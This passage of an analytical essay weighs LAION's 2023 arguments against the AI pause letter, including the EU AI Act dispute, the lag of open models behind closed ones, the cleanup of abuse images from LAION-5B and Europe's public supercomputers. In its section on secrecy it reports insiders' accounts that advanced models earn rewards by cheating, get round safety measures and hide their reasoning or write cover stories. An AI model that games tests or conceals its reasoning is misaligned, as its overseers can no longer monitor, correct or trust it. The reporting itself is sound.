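Schuhmann had a recent example in OpenAI, whose non-profit board had no financial stake in the company and was supposed to keep commercial interests in check. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 700 employees threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Schuhmann said the board had lost any real power when OpenAI agreed to share its research results with Microsoft, because everyone could then simply move there. He expected OpenAI to talk more about safety and otherwise carry on as before.

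The episode supports his distrust of the companies, but FLI distrusted them too. Its FAQ listed the concentration of economic power among AI's harms. If a company's own board cannot restrain it, that is a good argument for outside restraint.

A pause might even have reduced the dependence that Schuhmann feared. He warned that if the leaders slowed down, others would catch up. LAION was one of those others, and its planned open replica of GPT-4 would have closed more of the gap if OpenAI had paused. If Schuhmann replied that OpenAI would have carried on in secret, he would have to give up the argument about China, because OpenAI would then have kept its lead.

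The two dangers also differ in how easily people can undo them. Governments have broken up monopolies before, and a public competitor can still be useful if it arrives late. Nobody can reverse a loss of control that ends in extinction. Ranking dependence as the greater danger makes sense for someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely, so this argument relies on the same unknown probability as the one about cancer.

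### The dispute over "general purpose AI"

Schuhmann's more immediate worry was the EU's AI Act, then a draft law that would place the heaviest duties on uses of AI it classed as high-risk. He told devmio that it might put general-purpose systems like ChatGPT in that class. Anyone who trained or ran one would then have to document everything and complete long compliance checklists, which would be feasible for large companies but not for volunteer groups.

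LAION and its supporters made the same case to members of parliament in April 2023. In LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, they asked the EU to:

- make it reasonably possible for open-source developers to comply, and where appropriate exempt them from rules meant for closed services such as ChatGPT
- match the rules to a model's actual risk, and reconsider the term "general purpose AI", which they called vague
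- build the public supercomputers that the petition had demanded, and have the highest-risk systems tested there under tight security.

They objected to the term, arguing that a system's risk depends not only on its generality but also on its training data, computing power and intended use. Jitsev told Hahn that many ordinary programs for analysing images or language already met the draft's definition. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but it does not show that very capable general models need no special rules. In its own third request, LAION treats some systems as dangerous enough to test in isolation.

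Hoos signed both this letter and FLI's, so he evidently saw no contradiction between a short pause for the most powerful models and lighter rules for open research.

Schuhmann blamed Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of FLI, for the strictness of the draft. Hahn reports Schuhmann's view that Tegmark had pushed for tight regulation, and also makes the stronger claim that Tegmark came up with both the division between general-purpose and narrower AI and the proposal to class the general kind as high-risk. The evidence is a presentation Tegmark gave at a parliamentary hearing on 21 March 2022, a year before the pause letter. It shows that he argued for these ideas to the people writing the law, but not that he was the only one who did or that they adopted the ideas because of him. Hahn concludes more cautiously that at least Tegmark's and FLI's vocabulary reached a draft.

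Tegmark was still active in the debate on 27 April 2023, the day before LAION sent its letter, when he discussed how Europe might turn a pause into policy at an online event. The German think tank SNV published the event as *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?*

### The rules he would accept

Schuhmann did not oppose all regulation. He told devmio that he wanted rules for facial recognition and did not want anyone to monitor him all day. He thought it wrong to violate copyright or make harmful fakes, and he asked legislators to clarify how the EU's copyright exception for data mining applies to training AI. Hahn said that LAION and its supporters also welcomed the high-risk label for social scoring, in which authorities rate citizens by their behaviour, and agreed that the law should address bias.

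LAION had said in its letter to parliament that it championed AI oversight. In November Schuhmann sounded more sceptical, telling Jones that existing law was mostly enough. He said that a teenager who imitates someone's voice as a joke should not go to prison, but that someone who does it to steal money should be punished like any other fraudster.

All of these rules apply to what people do with AI. FLI also wanted rules for training the models. Schuhmann's approach works for fraud, where the police can find the culprit and a court can order compensation. It offers much less protection against a disaster on the scale FLI feared, because a court can act only afterwards.

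## The claims compared with events since 2023

The laboratories did not pause in 2023, so nobody can observe what a pause would have done. Of LAION's main claims, only the one about secrecy predicts the effects of a pause. Its claims about the concentration of power, the benefits of openness and the need for public computing can be checked more directly against events.

### Secrecy without a pause

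LAION expected a slowdown to push advanced research out of public view. By November 2026 much of it was out of public view even though there had been no slowdown. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies had models far more powerful than those they had released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer thought these models could be released safely.

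They worried mainly about controlling the models. Developers reward a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting round safety measures. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but according to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a cover story. Some insiders wanted to keep future models in-house, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

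This is poor evidence that pauses cause secrecy, since the laboratories withheld their best models when there was no pause. Mills' sources said the reason was fear of releasing something unsafe, and a pause would not have created that fear.

Schuhmann's own version of the argument holds up better. He had told Smith that companies like OpenAI would continue their research even if they could not release the results. Something close to this happened when companies hesitated to release their strongest models but kept training and using them. A ban on releases alone would therefore leave companies with systems that no outsider can examine. But FLI asked laboratories to stop training, and a company that complied would have no new model to withhold.

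A company that broke the pause might have been caught. The unreleased models of 2026 were not well hidden. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and unreleased models were also behind a break-in at Hugging Face. The companies were not trying to conceal that these models existed, as they would have during a pause. Still, a secret training run depends on many employees keeping quiet, and more than two dozen people talked to Mills.

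### How far behind the open models are

The strongest models still come from a few companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023. But open models are close behind.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

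Other measures show larger gaps. Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for early 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a longer lag on tests with private questions. One possible reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
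|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | best open model, general index | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | best American open model, same index | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general index, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

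These figures leave out the unreleased models. If Mills' sources are right, open models are further behind the best closed ones than the table suggests.

Most of the popular open models are Chinese. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

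The dependence that Schuhmann feared has eased, because a customer whose provider cuts them off can download an open-weight model that is a few months behind. But LAION wanted a public institution to provide that substitute. Companies have provided it instead, and they can stop publishing new weights whenever they choose.

Fully open models are still rare. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. One exception, which was not among the sixteen, is a Swiss model. A public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. LAION had complained in 2022 that OpenAI published CLIP without its training data. Most open models of 2026 also lack their training data, so researchers can test how the models behave but cannot check what they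 learned from.

The small gap also strengthens the argument about foreign rivals. FLI said in 2023 that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Moonshot is about three months behind, so American companies that paused alone for six months could lose their lead. They might keep it if Moonshot needs their newest models to learn from, as Orca needed GPT-4.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

The hardest test of LAION's claim that openness exposes faults involved its own dataset, LAION-5B. In September 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, received a tip from another researcher. According to Fortune (2023), that researcher had read image descriptions in a public dataset and suspected that some of the images showed child sexual abuse. Thiel then searched LAION-5B for such images.

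US law does not allow most institutions to view such images, even to check them. Thiel's team therefore relied mainly on hashes, short codes that software computes from an image to identify it. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images. A cryptographic hash finds exact copies, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also find slightly altered ones. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) also describes using classifiers and similarity searches to find candidates missing from the lists. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

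404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the team found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside experts validated 1,008. The team had examined about 32 million entries, roughly half of one per cent of the dataset. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) quotes the researchers' view that 1,008 was probably "a significant undercount".

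On 19 December, the day before Stanford's report was due out, LAION (2023) announced that it was withdrawing its datasets. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Researchers who find a security flaw normally warn the people responsible first, so that they can fix it before others exploit it, and LAION had a good case for the same treatment. But 404 Media found messages from 2021 in which LAION's leaders had already acknowledged that such images might have got into the data.

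LAION then had to find the links without opening them. In early 2023 it had computed a hash for every image, so that nobody could secretly replace the images behind its links. It compared those hashes with about 16 million supplied by the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel. On 30 August 2024 LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs (LAION, 2024). It had removed 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. It had also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private information about children.

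LAION called 2,236 links an upper bound and thought that more than half of them were already dead. The bound applies only to images that the partner organisations knew about, because an abuse image that nobody has reported would not be on the lists used for matching.

The case supports LAION's main point. The tip came from reading the captions and the audit from following the links, and no outsider could have done either with DALL-E's training data. The case also does not show that closed datasets were cleaner, since Thiel scanned only LAION's. But finding the images took a specialist working with child-protection organisations, more than a year after the dataset became public. LAION could have asked for the hash lists before publishing, and now recommends that everyone who builds such a dataset do so.

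The abuse images were harder to remove than to find, because LAION had published only links, which other people had used to download the pictures. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone with the full dataset had abuse images on their machines unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. LAION suggested that they compare their copies with Re-LAION-5B and delete whatever was missing from the new version. The two versions differ by tens of millions of mostly harmless entries, so the comparison does not reveal which ones are illegal. However, this method cleans only the copies whose holders use it.

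Models trained on LAION-5B were a further problem. Stability AI said it had filtered the data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Stanford recommended that, where feasible, developers stop distributing models trained on the dataset. Runway, which had worked with Stability AI, took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face around the time Re-LAION-5B appeared, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal came about eight months after Stanford's report and did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

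Thiel concluded that LAION should not have released a copy of the web "without a lot more rigorous attention". LAION still held that open datasets are the safest kind because anyone can inspect them, but it now requires people who want Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

### Europe's public computers

LAION asked for at least 100,000 accelerators in one place. Europe's most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER, has about 24,000. It is in Jülich, where Jitsev works. The TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers placed it in the top ten in November 2026, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body. A second European machine in the same class is due in 2027.

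JUPITER has six times as many accelerators as JUWELS and about as many as OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. Public researchers in Europe could therefore train a model of GPT-4's size, which was LAION's first goal, though by late 2026 GPT-4 was more than three years old.

The planned AI gigafactories are closer to what the petition proposed. When the European Commission announced them in February 2025, it described sites with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips each. This matches the petition's number but does not show that LAION influenced the plan. In July 2026 the EU opened bidding for up to seven sites. According to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, the EU hoped for over €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors. If all seven sites are built, that is about €4.3 billion per site, not far from the $5 billion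 in Schuhmann's slides.

Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, wrote that only about €1 billion of the hoped-for money had been committed and that the chips would be American. Europe would depend less on American models but would still need American hardware.

Public bodies and private users from the participating countries will be able to use the gigafactories, according to ServerNews' report on the tender (2026). Schuhmann had wanted everyone who used the public machine to publish their models and data. It is unclear whether gigafactory users will have to publish anything, and the investors providing two-thirds of the money would have reason to resist such a rule. In November 2025 LAION signed the Open Source Initiative's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), a letter asking European leaders to reserve part of their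 publicly funded computing capacity for open-source and public-interest AI.

### Old arguments, new advocates

Companies made several of LAION's arguments again in July 2026, when the US government was considering restrictions on open models. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they argued that closed models leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open ones. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. Schuhmann had similarly argued that a decent majority with superpowers could stop the rest. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories. According to Mozilla, the government decided against a ban.

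The signatories included Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, the three companies that LAION's petition had named as monopolists. OpenAI and Google still kept their strongest models closed. NVIDIA, which also signed, sells the chips that many customers would use to run open models. The companies asked for shared datasets and more computing power for researchers, but they defended open weights rather than fully open models. They also wrote about American leadership, whereas LAION had wanted an international effort. EleutherAI signed, but LAION did not.

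The companies admitted that developers cannot control weights once they have released them. This matters when a model can be used for attacks, as in a case Epoch AI reported in October. Epoch used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases from those fixes, for about $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model to look for flaws, but that does not protect users who have not received the update.

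Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. The company said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

The case for slowing down also had new advocates. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. They wanted governments to make a pause possible but did not ask for one, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out.

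Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, one of the signatories, reprinted the full text in *Import AI 467*. In it, the employees conceded much of what Schuhmann had said about competition. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Schuhmann had concluded from this that slowing down was a lost battle, but the employees concluded that governments needed a way to slow everyone at once, which would also make secret work harder if it included inspections.

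Pachocki went further in September. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026), he wanted voluntary slowdowns by leading laboratories to become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards. He warned that reading a model's written reasoning was becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Yet OpenAI planned to address these dangers by building an automated AI researcher, which could speed up AI development.

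OpenAI's support for open weights is compatible with its chief scientist's call for a slowdown, because a company can publish weaker models while it delays stronger ones. However, neither July letter includes LAION's demand for a public laboratory under elected oversight. The proposal still depends mainly on European researchers such as Hoos, who already supported it in 2023.
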